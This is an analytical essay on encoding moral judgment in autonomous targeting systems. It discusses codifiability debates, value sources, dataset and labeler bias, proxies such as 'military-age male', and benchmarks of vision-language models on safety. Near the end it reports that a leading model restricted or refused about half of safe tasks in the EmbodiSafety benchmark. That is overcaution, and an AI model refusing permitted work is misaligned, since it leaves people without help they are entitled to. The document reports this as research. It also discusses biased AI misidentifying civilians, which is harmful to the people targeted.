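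Barbara Herman, a philosopher who defends Immanuel Kant's ethics, explained in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1985) why any moral principle depends on this kind of noticing. Kant's test for an action is whether a person could will that everyone act on the same *maxim*, meaning a statement of what the person intends to do and why. The test applies only to the maxim someone brings to it, so a soldier who describes an action as "clearing the trench" will test something different from one who describes it as "shooting a man who has given up". Herman argued that people therefore need *rules of moral salience*, which they acquire in their upbringing. These rules pick out the features of a situation that call for moral attention, but they do not lay down duties. A child who has learned that other people's pain matters will notice when a playmate is hurt, but still has to work out what to do.

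This is close to what a proto-conscience is supposed to provide, and it explains why one could be useful to a machine that can't judge. But in Herman's account, people learn why persons matter as they learn the rules, so they can recognize when the rules have left someone out. A targeting system with a fixed list couldn't correct it this way. A person would have to notice the omission, perhaps after a strike had killed someone the list left out.

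Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy make the more radical objection that a feature can count in favor of an act in one setting and against it in another. In Dancy's example, having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender stole it from a library. The laws of war contain similar reversals. Under Article 42, soldiers may not shoot at someone parachuting from an aircraft in distress, but may shoot at descending airborne troops. A rifle usually suggests a combatant, yet civil defense workers may carry light weapons for self-defense without losing their protection.

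A defender of rules can reply that these cases only call for more exact descriptions. "Parachuting" has no fixed significance, but "parachuting from an aircraft in distress" always protects the person descending, and the protocol is worded accordingly. John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) contains the best-known answer, which is that however carefully someone drafts the rules, applying them mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. The protocol gives this some support, because its drafters fell back on words such as "feasible", "reasonable" and "in the circumstances", which leave the remaining cases to the judgment of whoever applies the rule. That isn't proof, since the drafters may have run out of time or agreement rather than reached the limits of what rules can express.

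Particularism is a bigger problem for a system that assigns each feature a fixed weight than for one that only reports features. A parachute is worth reporting whether it counts for or against an attack. But if Dancy and McDowell are right, nobody can say in advance that the list of features worth reporting is complete.

### The argument from codifiability

Some opponents of autonomous weapons have turned this into an argument that no such weapon could ever be good enough. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made it in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). John Danaher, a legal scholar who writes on the philosophy of technology, reconstructs its core in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015). In slightly different words, it runs:

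1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

A conclusion about war needs at least one more premise, for example that whoever selects the targets must be able to exercise moral judgment. Purves and his coauthors take such a principle from just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how people may fight. They accept that large enough benefits could outweigh the objection, so they do not conclude that every use of autonomous weapons is wrong.

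They base premise 1 on how computers work. Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, argued that a computer has to follow explicit instructions and that these can never capture the unspoken knowledge in human decisions. They cite McDowell, Dancy and others for premise 2. They also find support among philosophers who believe in moral principles but think that applying one takes judgment, because a rule for applying the principle would itself need a rule for applying it, and so on without end.

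Danaher objects that premise 1 overlooks machine learning. Programmers can give a machine many cases and a method for finding patterns in them, and the machine derives principles from them without anyone having to state those principles. Danaher adds that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a human brain would also avoid the problem.

This objection exposes an ambiguity in "codifiable". In a narrow sense, moral judgment is codifiable if people could write down principles that anyone could apply mechanically. McDowell gives good reasons to doubt that they could, but premise 1 is false in this sense, because a trained network needs no such principles. In a broad sense, moral judgment is codifiable if any program could reproduce it, including one made of billions of learned numbers that nobody can interpret. Premise 1 is then true, but McDowell's argument no longer supports premise 2. A wise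 person's judgments come from a finite brain, even though that person doesn't consult a complete rulebook, and McDowell does not show that no program could produce the same judgments. The argument needs both premises to be true in the same sense of "codifiable", and it doesn't establish both in either sense.

As a fallback, Purves and his coauthors suggest that moral judgment may require consciousness or practical wisdom, and that no computer could have these. This is a separate claim about minds, and Danaher considers it far too uncertain to support an argument about what is impossible in principle. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, likewise challenges the claim that autonomous weapons can never comply with the laws of war because machines lack human understanding.

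### How far learning from cases goes

Even if the impossibility argument fails, a trained system might not notice the right things. One reason is that its input may lack the information it needs. Suppose that a system receives only a close-up image of a parachutist, and that in a share *q* of the cases that look exactly like this one, the person has escaped from an aircraft in distress. Then no system, however well trained, can have an error rate on such images below the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. If *q* is one half, it can do no better than chance. Additional input, such as a radar record of a burning aircraft, would help.

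A system that learns from cases also leaves people unsure what it has learned. Schieman has some sympathy with the view that armies need only machines whose behavior complies with the law, whether or not they represent the law internally. But he points out that a network trained on examples of lawful conduct would not learn that deliberately attacking civilians is always illegal. At best it would learn a close approximation, perhaps that one doesn't attack civilians, other things being equal. The two rules could agree on every training case but differ when attacking civilians would bring an unusually large advantage.

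Schieman also worries that networks cope badly with situations unlike their training data. That concern is weaker now than when he wrote, in the early days of ChatGPT, because models have become much better at unfamiliar tasks. The concern about which rule a network has learned remains, because even a highly capable system could follow a slightly wrong rule very consistently.

Lin and colleagues favor a hybrid, in which explicit rules constrain a system that otherwise learns from experience. An engineer could program "never aim at a civilian" as an absolute prohibition and leave a trained network to recognize civilians. This would deal with the exception for large advantages but not with mistakes about who is a civilian, because the prohibition is only as reliable as the network's recognition of civilians. If the network labels the man repairing the pipe as a fighter, the program will follow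 the rule as coded and still aim at him.

How much this matters depends on how well human soldiers would do instead. Purves and his coauthors distinguish empirical mistakes, such as missing a relevant fact, from moral mistakes in weighing the facts and practical mistakes in carrying out a decision. They accept that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who selects the wrong target 20 percent of the time, and a machine without moral judgment that does so 5 percent of the time. The figures are invented, but the example shows why critics can't rely only on the objection that moral judgment can't be codified. Purves and his coauthors answer with a further argument about acting for the right reasons. The distinction between empirical and moral mistakes is also less clear for inferred and evaluative features.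 A system that wrongly reports that a civilian is "taking a direct part in hostilities" may have misread the facts or used the wrong standard for what counts as "direct".

### A device built to harm

Lin and colleagues call Asimov's laws "simply inapplicable" to the military because a weapon cannot have "do no harm" as its basic rule. They also reject a general program of altruism, and say that a military robot should be fierce toward enemies, helpful to allies and reliable in telling them apart. This is the wrong distinction, because a robot could meet that description perfectly and still kill an enemy soldier who had surrendered, or a civilian on the enemy's side. Elsewhere in their report they do require robots to obey the laws of war, which allow soldiers to attack some enemies but not others.

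A harm ontology cannot draw this line by itself. By its definition, a working missile endangers everyone within range. A system that raised an alarm whenever its own weapon endangered a person would raise one before almost every strike on people, lawful or not. It would need a second condition, which applies to a person *p* at a time *t*:

off-limits(*p*, *t*) holds if *p* is a civilian who is not taking a direct part in hostilities at *t*, or if *p* is hors de combat at *t*.

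A fuller version would add others, such as military medics and chaplains. The time is included because the answer can change while the weapon is in the air. The condition rules out aiming at *p*. If *p* is a civilian who is merely near a lawful target, the expected harm to *p* counts in the proportionality comparison instead, so the system must also track whom the weapon is aimed at.

Hutler and colleagues use the term "Partnership Principle" for the rule that doctors may not hand a robot a task if doing so would violate their own obligations. This rule carries over from hospitals to war better than nonmaleficence does. A commander's obligations include the rules in Protocol I, so a commander would need good reason to believe that the weapon can identify people who may not be attacked.

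Much of the information a targeting system would need is not in any image. Membership in an armed force is a fact about an organization, and a man remains a member when he takes off his uniform. A tarpaulin can hide whether a driver is delivering shells or flour. Some of this information could come from intelligence reports, intercepted messages or hours of earlier observation, but the system would then depend on those sources being accurate and recently checked. A weapon that targets only warships on the open sea needs few such facts, but one that looks for fighters in an occupied village needs them for every adult it sees. Wherever they were missing, the presumption in Article 50 would require it to hold fire.

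## Encoding agreed values without importing bias

The law leaves gaps in a targeting system's specification, such as how much doubt an attacker may disregard, and whoever builds the system fills them, knowingly or not. Swett and colleagues wanted methods for AI to "encode our values, morals, and ethics", but did not explain who "our" refers to. It could mean the engineers, the US armed forces, American voters or humanity as a whole. Only the last of these includes the people who live where the weapon flies, who have the most to lose from its mistakes.

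Even a system that only detects things depends on such choices. If it reports ambulances but not funeral processions, either someone decided that funerals don't merit a warning or nobody thought of them.

### Where a designer could look for values

| Source | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty law | States negotiated it across borders, and it binds them whatever an engineer thinks | It leaves words like "excessive" open, and some states never joined |
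| A military's own values | Soldiers already train by them, and commanders can enforce them | One side in the war writes them, and a new government can rewrite them |
| Expert panels | Members can study hard cases and have to give reasons | They are few and appointed, and the public may reject their answer |
| Public surveys | They reach people whom panels overlook | Answers depend on the wording and on who responds |
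| Learned human judgments | They cover cases for which nobody wrote a rule | A system can learn people's prejudices along with their good sense |

Designers can combine treaty law with the military's own values. Swett and colleagues describe another project at the laboratory in which a program learns in simulation and receives a penalty whenever its choices break mission rules. Those rules include the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and US policy.

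This gets harder when the sources disagree, as they do about age. Protocol I requires special respect for children. In 2017, a German government commission on self-driving cars said that in an unavoidable crash, the software must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Surveys show the public strongly prefers to save the young. A designer who wanted to use all three would have to decide which one takes priority, with no rule for doing so in any of them.

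### The Moral Machine

The best-known survey evidence comes from *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Visitors to its website decided what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In one scenario, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal, while swerving would kill the man, woman and boy in the car. A session contained 13 such accidents. The scenarios varied nine factors, including age, sex, fitness, social status and the number of lives at stake. About 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

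For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often people spared one kind of character than the other, averaged over everything else. For age, the result was:

P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if old) = 0.49.

Each accident had only two outcomes, and people saved the younger group roughly three times in four. The other strong preferences were for humans over animals and for more lives over fewer. People also showed weaker but clear preferences for athletes over overweight people and for executives over homeless people.

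About 493,000 users also answered questions about themselves. Age, sex, income, education, politics and religion made little difference to their choices and never reversed a preference. Choices varied more between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into western, eastern and southern clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

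The sample was huge but not representative, because people found the website themselves and many were young, educated men. The format also shaped the results. When Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, added an option to treat the two groups equally, most people chose it. Much of the apparent support for saving executives may therefore have come from forcing people to choose between the groups.

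Even the order of questions can affect people's moral judgments. Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, asked 199 people about a repairman, or a repair robot, who could divert a runaway train to kill one miner and save four. When the repairman did nothing, 14 percent of those who judged him first called this wrong, compared with 35 percent of those who had just judged a robot that did nothing. A designer who took values from this survey would get a different answer depending on the order of the questions.

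The Moral Machine was still influential. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu et al., 2018) used answers from 1.3 million of its users to build a program that predicts how people would vote in a new dilemma and acts on the predicted result. But in these dilemmas a self-driving car has to hit someone, whereas a weapon can nearly always hold fire.

### Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million moral judgments of everyday situations, compiled from existing datasets. One dataset used votes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A user typed in a situation and Delphi returned a verdict. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child acceptable, and killing one to please a child wrong.

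On new examples from the same collection, Delphi gave the correct judgment, meaning the one people had given, 92.8 percent of the time, against 60.2 percent for GPT-3, a leading language model of the time. The score depends on how many categories the answers are divided into. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) gives Delphi's accuracy as 80.4 percent with three possible verdicts, "good", "discretionary" and "bad", but 94.5 percent when "good" and "discretionary" count as one.

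*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that nobody knows what a representative sample of moral situations would look like, so nobody can show that Delphi's training data is one. It also points out that the data mixed different kinds of judgment. Delphi's outputs included medical advice (it is bad to drink soy milk if you have a soy allergy) and a religious rule (Mormons shouldn't drink coffee).

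Members of the public sent the Delphi demo over four million queries and found a more serious problem, racial bias. Futurism reported in 2021 that Delphi called a white man walking toward you at night "okay" and a Black man doing so "concerning". A targeting system with that association would treat some people as threats because of their skin color.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that Delphi was biased and inconsistent, and released an improved version. They described Delphi as only half of a method they took from the philosopher John Rawls, which revises principles in light of common moral judgments and rejects common judgments that conflict with justice. Delphi supplies the common judgments, so something else must reject the unjust ones.

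General-purpose language models have since become far more capable than GPT-3, but their moral judgments still have to come from some source. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on dilemmas based on the Moral Machine in more than 100 languages. The match between models' choices and people's preferences varied significantly with the language of the question. Newer models may be more consistent, but a coalition whose members query one system in English, Polish and Turkish would have to check whether its judgments differ between those languages.

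### Matching the machine to one medic

The US military's research agency, DARPA, took a different approach in its In the Moment program. When it announced the program, DARPA (2022) observed that two seasoned leaders facing the same scenario may make different decisions. The program therefore measures how a particular person decides and sets an algorithm to decide the same way, rather than looking for one answer that everyone accepts. Most of the work so far has been on military triage, choosing whom to treat first when there are too many wounded.

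The software company Kitware built some of these algorithms. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* explains that a language model gives each option *o* a rating *s*(*o*) for how strongly it expresses an attribute. A simple formula then picks the option whose rating is closest to the medic's own score *t*, which is the option with the smallest |*s*(*o*) − *t*|.

*ALIGN* (2025), which describes a related system, illustrates the effect with a scenario in which a thief and the person who tried to stop the thief are both injured, the thief more severely. The unadjusted model treats the thief first. When set to value "moral desert" highly, it treats the other person first because that person has more "moral merit". In Kitware's formula, with invented numbers, treating the thief first might rate 0.1 for this attribute and treating the other person first 0.9. A medic who scores 0.8 would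 then get an algorithm that treats the other person first, and a medic who scores 0.2 would get one that treats the thief first.

The latest published results are in slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They measured four attributes in 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, including how far each favored patients who were not to blame for the situation and members of the same unit. Participants then saw decisions by algorithms that matched them to varying degrees. When they had to choose between a matched algorithm and an unadjusted one, they picked the matched one 85 percent of the time. That equals the target Kitware gives for the program's current phase, up from 60 percent. Matching correlated more weakly with trust, at about 0.22, and so accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation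 in trust.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory ran its own trial of the method in October 2025, according to its March 2026 announcement, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*. Participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they had assessed was an AI. The announcement gave no results.

These experiments measure whether people trust a machine that shares their priorities, but they do not show that the priorities are good. A medic who favors his own unit would presumably trust an algorithm that does the same, but Article 10 of Protocol I forbids distinctions among the wounded on any but medical grounds. An army medic who made a badly wounded enemy wait because he thought the man deserved it would break that rule, and so would one who let an algorithm with the same priorities decide. *DecisionFlow* (2025) lists 12 settings for a triage model, one of which is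 "low fairness". Researchers have good reason to test whether they can produce that setting, but some settings should not be available to anyone in a real system.

The approach also has a more basic limit for weapons, which is that people in the path of a missile would have no say in choosing the settings. It was reasonable to ask medics whom they trust, because medics are the ones who delegate, but the patients had no say either. Excluding the people affected matters more as the program moves toward what Kitware calls "human-off-the-loop delegation", for now in cybersecurity.

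### Who is in the training images

Bias can enter a neural network through its training data even if its designers choose sound values. In *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, Bruun and Bo (2025) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute define bias as a systemic and unfair inclination toward or against certain people. They warn that a biased system may mistake some civilians for threats and fail to detect others. For example, a system that counts civilians near a target may miss wheelchair users if few appear in its training images.

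Their evidence is qualitative, from interviews and a workshop. The best measurements come from research on self-driving cars. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images and found that they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, found that detection was about five points less accurate for pedestrians with darker skin than for those with lighter skin. Neither the time of day nor pedestrians being partly hidden explained the gap. Giving the smaller group more weight in training reduced it.

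These figures don't carry over directly to drones, which look down from much farther away and often use thermal cameras. Skin color should matter less to a camera that records heat. But children are smaller than adults in any kind of image, so detectors are still likely to miss them more often unless engineers train and test for this. Failing to detect children is an especially bad error for a weapon, because their presence is one of the clearest signs that a group is civilian.

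A network can also exaggerate a pattern in its data. Acheson (2025) said in a speech at the United Nations, *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, that AI amplifies human bias as well as replicating it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues measured such an effect in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017). Cooking was 33 percent more likely to involve women than men in their training images, and 68 percent more likely in the trained model's predictions.

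Bruun and Bo recommend using data that represents the place where an army will use the system, and having diverse teams collect and label it. They acknowledge the drawback that someone has to gather detailed information about the local population. For example, a detector might become more accurate in a village only after drones have filmed its residents for months.

### Who labels them

Representative images still need labels, and labelers may disagree. Suppose 100 people label whether a gathering in drone footage is hostile. The footage shows men with rifles in a courtyard, some of them shooting into the air. Seventy of the labelers live in the city where the contractor has its office, and 63 of them answer yes. The other 30 come from the district in the footage, and 27 of them answer no, because families there celebrate weddings this way. In total, 66 people say yes and 34 say no.

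The usual practice is to store only the majority answer, so the footage enters the training data as "hostile", and the 27 people who recognized a wedding have no effect on the network. If the contractor labels a thousand weddings this way, the network will be trained to classify all of them as hostile gatherings.

The result depends on whom the contractor hired. If each community keeps answering as before, changing the mix of labelers changes the label:

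| From the city | From the district | Answers of "hostile" | Stored label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 66 | Hostile |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | Tie |
| 30 | 70 | 34 | Not hostile |

The alternative is to keep the whole distribution of answers. During training, a network adjusts its output *p* to make a penalty as small as possible. If *h* is the share of labelers who answered "hostile", a standard penalty is:

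*L*(*p*) = −*h* ln *p* − (1 − *h*) ln(1 − *p*).

This is smallest when *p* = *h*. Majority vote sets *h* to 1, so the network learns to output a probability near 1 that the gathering is hostile. With the full distribution, *h* is 0.66 and the network learns to output about 0.66. With *d* at 0.1, the threshold from the previous section would permit an attack on the gathering at the first output but not at the second.

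But 0.66 describes the labelers, not the probability that the gathering is hostile, and it would fall to 0.34 with the third mix in the table. It is better to keep the two communities' answers separate, as 90 percent and 10 percent. A system trained to predict both numbers could show that people who know the district see the scene differently, which is more useful than an average. This requires recording where labelers come from, and it works only if the contractor hired people from the district.

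The two communities in this example may share the same values. Both may think it wrong to bomb a wedding, but only one knows what a wedding looks like there. In other cases the disagreement is moral, for example over whether a boy carrying ammunition should count as a fighter or a victim. Keeping the distribution preserves both kinds of disagreement, but someone still has to check the facts in the first case and make a decision in the second.

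Disagreement of this kind can also make a system look much better than it is. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon et al., 2021) reexamined software that detects abusive comments online. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the software scored 0.95 against the majority's labels but 0.73 against the stable opinions of individual labelers. The study used comments rather than combat footage, but majority labels would hide disagreement about combat footage in the same way.

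### Which features stand for a status

Bias can also enter through the choice of proxies, which matter most when fighters wear no uniform. Bruun and Bo describe a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers also rely on them. Another system might treat a group of armed men as a target in a place where people carry rifles to hunt or celebrate. Such systems would be wrong about who these people are even if every image were sharp and every label consistent.

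The most notorious proxy is "military-age male". SIPRI (2024) cites research on armies that assumed men of a certain age in a certain place were lawful targets. In 2012, the New York Times reported in *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* that the US government in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence cleared them after their deaths. This practice also distorts the evidence about the proxy's accuracy, because civilians it misidentifies are recorded as combatants.

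The category can be misleading. Imagine a village of 1,000 people with 250 men of fighting age, 20 of whom are fighters. The proxy marks all 250 men, so it catches every fighter and would get a perfect score on a test that counted only missed fighters. But 230 of the men it marks, or 92 percent, are civilians.

Few error rates have been published for real systems. One comes from *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), a +972 Magazine investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said a program had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, using signs such as frequent changes of phone or address. A manual check of several hundred cases reportedly found it right about 90 percent of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been wrongly marked, with only a loose connection to militant groups or none. The officers said that before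 a strike they often checked only that the target was a man. If so, the check meant to catch the program's mistakes used sex as a proxy for being a militant. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the program as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

Better proxies can reduce such errors, but choosing a proxy partly means choosing who bears the risk. Bruun and Bo therefore suggest restricting autonomous weapons to situations that don't require assessing human activity or characteristics, such as attacks on clearly identifiable military objects with no civilians nearby. They think removing all bias from a military system is nearly impossible, but argue that the legal duty to take constant care to spare civilians may require states to reduce it.

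### Can agreement remove bias?

One might hope to avoid these problems by encoding only what nearly everyone agrees on. A theorem the Marquis de Condorcet proved in the eighteenth century gives some reason for that hope. For example, if 101 labelers answer independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

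But by the same calculation, if each labeler has only a 40 percent chance of being right about a scene, perhaps because none of them knows the local customs, the majority will be right about 2 percent of the time. Labelers with the same background also don't make independent mistakes, so hiring more of them adds confidence without adding much information.

The Moral Machine gives an example with values instead of facts. Its worldwide results showed a clear preference for saving executives over homeless people, and none of the personal characteristics that Awad and colleagues examined reversed it. If agreement were the test, this preference would qualify for encoding, but few people would defend it as a principle. Another shared view shaped an attack in February 2010, when US helicopters fired on three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan and killed as many as 23 civilians. *Anatomy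 of an Afghan War Tragedy* (Cloud, 2011) reconstructs the events from transcripts. Analysts watching the drone video in Florida reported possible children. Members of the drone crew in Nevada doubted this because they already believed the convoy was hostile, and the children became "adolescents" in later reports. The analysts' dissent was the most valuable information available, and a majority vote of everyone watching might well have discarded it.

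Agreement is still some evidence that a rule is unbiased. If people with different backgrounds and opposed interests accept a rule, it is less likely to serve only one of them. The near-universal acceptance of the rule against attacking the wounded is evidence of this kind, since every army expects to have wounded of its own. The strength of the evidence depends on who took part in the agreement and whether they could have refused. The people in the video took no part in the consensus among the contractor's employees and could not have refused it.

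### The case for democratic institutions

Hutler and colleagues want democratic institutions to settle the trade-offs that affect everyone. They compare such decisions to public health policy, where several choices can be morally permissible and a society still has to pick one. Setting the amount of doubt that a weapon may disregard is a decision of this kind. A lower limit protects more civilians but may expose soldiers to fighters whom the weapon spares, and engineers have no special authority to distribute that risk.

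Even a survey with 40 million answers isn't a legitimate way to decide which values to encode, because its respondents don't have to give reasons, hear from the people affected or live with the result. A legislature can hold hearings, call experts, publish its reasons and change the rule after a disaster, and voters can remove its members. Surveys and expert panels could still inform the legislature's decision.

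The people most at risk usually live in another country and have no vote, so a majority at home might accept more deaths among foreign civilians to protect its own soldiers. Fair voting procedures don't solve this problem, because they ensure fairness only among voters. Treaty law partly solves it by limiting what any national majority may choose, and other states, including those whose citizens are at risk, helped negotiate those limits. A legislature could therefore require more caution than the protocol does but not less. Treaties still leave out people whose governments don't represent them, so a legislature would also need testimony from communities that have lived under drones.

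Institutions also need the power to act on disagreement. *When Disagreement Matters* examines disputes over national-security technology, including Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to analyze drone footage, and the use of Starlink satellites in Ukraine. It identifies three ways such disputes fail to produce accountable decisions: a private company may hold a veto, an organization may absorb dissent without changing course, or agreed limits may not bind the people who deploy the system. Only one of the disputes reached a forum with authority to resolve it.

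The same paper stresses that outsiders must be able to verify the technical evidence. For a targeting system, this evidence would include how often it fails to recognize children, how labelers from different communities answered, and which features it treats as signs that someone is a fighter. Much of this would normally be secret. A parliamentary committee could examine it behind closed doors, as some already do with intelligence. But a committee that received only an overall accuracy figure could approve the system without learning that it mistakes weddings for hostile gatherings.

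## Detecting morally salient features in images: methods and results

Once a designer has decided which features a targeting system should report, the system still has to find them in camera images. Engineers have two main ways to do this. They can detect objects, build a graph of how the objects relate and apply rules to it. Or they can give the image to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text and produces text, and prompt it to identify what matters morally in the scene and explain why.

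An invented scene shows how the two methods differ. A drone films a farmyard from above, where a man lies on his back. A second man kneels next to him with a hand on his chest, and a rifle leans against a wall ten meters away.

### Building a graph and applying rules

First, an object detector draws a labeled box around each object or person it finds. A pose estimator, a network that locates each person's joints, then shows that one man is lying down and the other is kneeling. Another network predicts how pairs of boxes relate. The result is a *scene graph*, with entries much like those in the Johns Hopkins harm ontology: (man A, lies on, ground), (man B, touches, man A), (rifle, is far from, man A).

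The system then searches the graph for patterns, using rules that people wrote in advance. One rule might flag a possible wounded person whenever someone is lying still with no weapon in reach. Another might flag possible medical care when somebody kneels beside that person and touches them. The system outputs a warning and the graph entries that triggered it.

Such a rule works only if the graph contains every entry it needs. If the networks find each of the *k* entries independently with probability *r*, the rule works with probability *r*^*k*. With five entries and *r* at 0.9, that is 0.59, so the system would miss about four in ten of the wounded people the rule was written for.

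### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model cuts the image into small squares, turns each square into a list of numbers and processes these lists together with the words of a question. It has learned from a vast number of images and texts which words are likely to come next, and it writes its answer piece by piece. If someone asks which people in the farmyard an attack might wrong, it could answer that one man seems to be wounded and the other is treating him, without anyone having to write a rule about kneeling.

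Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes how the Gemini Robotics 1.5 model analyzed a video of a child near an electrical outlet. The model marked the frame in which the danger was imminent and supplied a written assessment.

| | Scene graph and rules | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only the objects, relations and patterns that people included | Many situations that nobody listed |
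| Explanation | The entries that triggered the rule | A text that may not reflect what determined the answer |
| Speed | Fast enough for live video on a small computer | The best models run in data centers and may take seconds |
| Typical failure | No warning, because an entry or a rule is missing | A fluent wrong answer, or different answers to similar images |

Engineers can also combine the methods. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, trained a robot model on 200 examples, each with an image and a rule about what the robot could safely handle. The model learned to list every object, mark whether each one satisfied the rule, and then point to the permitted ones. In one test case, the rule forbade touching anything hot from friction, and the image showed a smoking rope. The original model pointed at the rope, while the retrained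 model marked it as forbidden and pointed elsewhere. Across the whole test, the retrained model broke the rules less often than any leading model in the comparison, and its reasoning was about half as long as before. Like a scene graph, the list lets a person see which object the model got wrong.

### Benchmarks of moral judgment

Several research groups have tested whether vision-language models can judge the morality of what an image shows. An early benchmark, *MM-MoralBench* (2024), used 1,160 invented wrongs, illustrated with AI-generated images and dialogue in speech bubbles. A model could often answer from the dialogue without understanding the picture. To prevent this, *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models on images without captions, including 1,264 from Moralise, a collection of real-world scenes.

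In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) paired each of 8,444 generated images with one or more written actions, 21,977 in all, and three people rated how acceptable each action was. The image could change how acceptable an action seemed. One image shows an overheated person with a concerned older adult in a public place in daylight. Accepting an opened bottle of water from an older stranger sounds risky, but people rated it neutral with this image. They judged pressuring someone to drink from an opened bottle clearly wrong with or without the image.

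The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller open models. They all scored between 0.93 and 0.95 out of 1 on an overall measure of ranking. But when two actions shared an image and their average ratings differed by at least one point out of five, the models put them in the right order only 53 to 62 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and a single human rater agreed with the other two about 72 percent of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these figures may understate what is now possible.

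The raters were English speakers from the United States and Britain who judged everyday behavior. A targeting system would rarely have to rank actions so finely. It would more often have to find the people who could be harmed, which is closer to what physical safety benchmarks measure.

### DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark and its successors

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes ASIMOV, a Google DeepMind robot safety benchmark unrelated to the DARPA program of the same name. Part of the benchmark started from ordinary photographs of homes and offices. A model proposed a change that would make a scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The model then wrote instructions for a robot in that scene, and people voted on which were undesirable.

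Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels 83.6 percent of the time across the whole benchmark, which also included questions without images. It agreed 87.7 percent of the time with the best set of written rules in its prompt. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that a model could often judge the instructions without looking at the picture, so they made a smaller set by hand with instructions such as "Place finger under this", where the answer depends on what "this" is.

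Jindal and colleagues based the second version on hospital injury reports. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the most likely injury in written scenarios 92.3 percent of the time on average. They did worse at recognizing risks in short generated videos, by 40 percent for GPT-5, 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and less for Gemini. The models also had to identify the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by about 0.75 seconds on average.

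Newer models do better. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's robot models beat Gemini 3.0 Flash at perceiving injury risks by 6 percent in text and 10 percent in video. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes significant further gains, but still tells users not to rely on the model where a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure someone.

The most recent large test also asked models what to do about a hazard. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,092 tasks based on 351 single images and 540 tasks based on short image sequences. All the images came from generated videos. A model had to choose the right type of response, such as proceeding, refusing or taking precautions, then identify the risk and propose a workable action. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting everything right in 56.1 percent of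 the single-image tasks and 61.5 percent of the sequence tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 55.8 and 57.2 percent. Both companies have since released stronger models.

The result for the single-image tasks breaks down into three steps:

0.726 × 0.959 × 0.806 ≈ 0.561.

Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right type of response 72.6 percent of the time. In 95.9 percent of those cases it also identified the risk correctly, and when it got both right, it proposed a workable action 80.6 percent of the time. Cui and colleagues did not score its account of the risk when it chose the wrong type of response, so it is less clear how well it understood the danger in those cases.

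Its mistakes were mostly on the side of caution. It would have gone ahead with 4.6 percent of the single-image tasks that called for some safeguard (roughly its miss rate), and it restricted or refused 49.2 percent of the safe tasks (roughly its false alarm rate).

### Recognizing wounds and surrender

Results on detecting household hazards are only indirect evidence about detecting people hors de combat. Protective emblems are the easiest battlefield feature to detect. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) showed that a standard object detector could find red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. The paper rated such problems, including recognizing surrender, as "easy to difficult, but not impossible".

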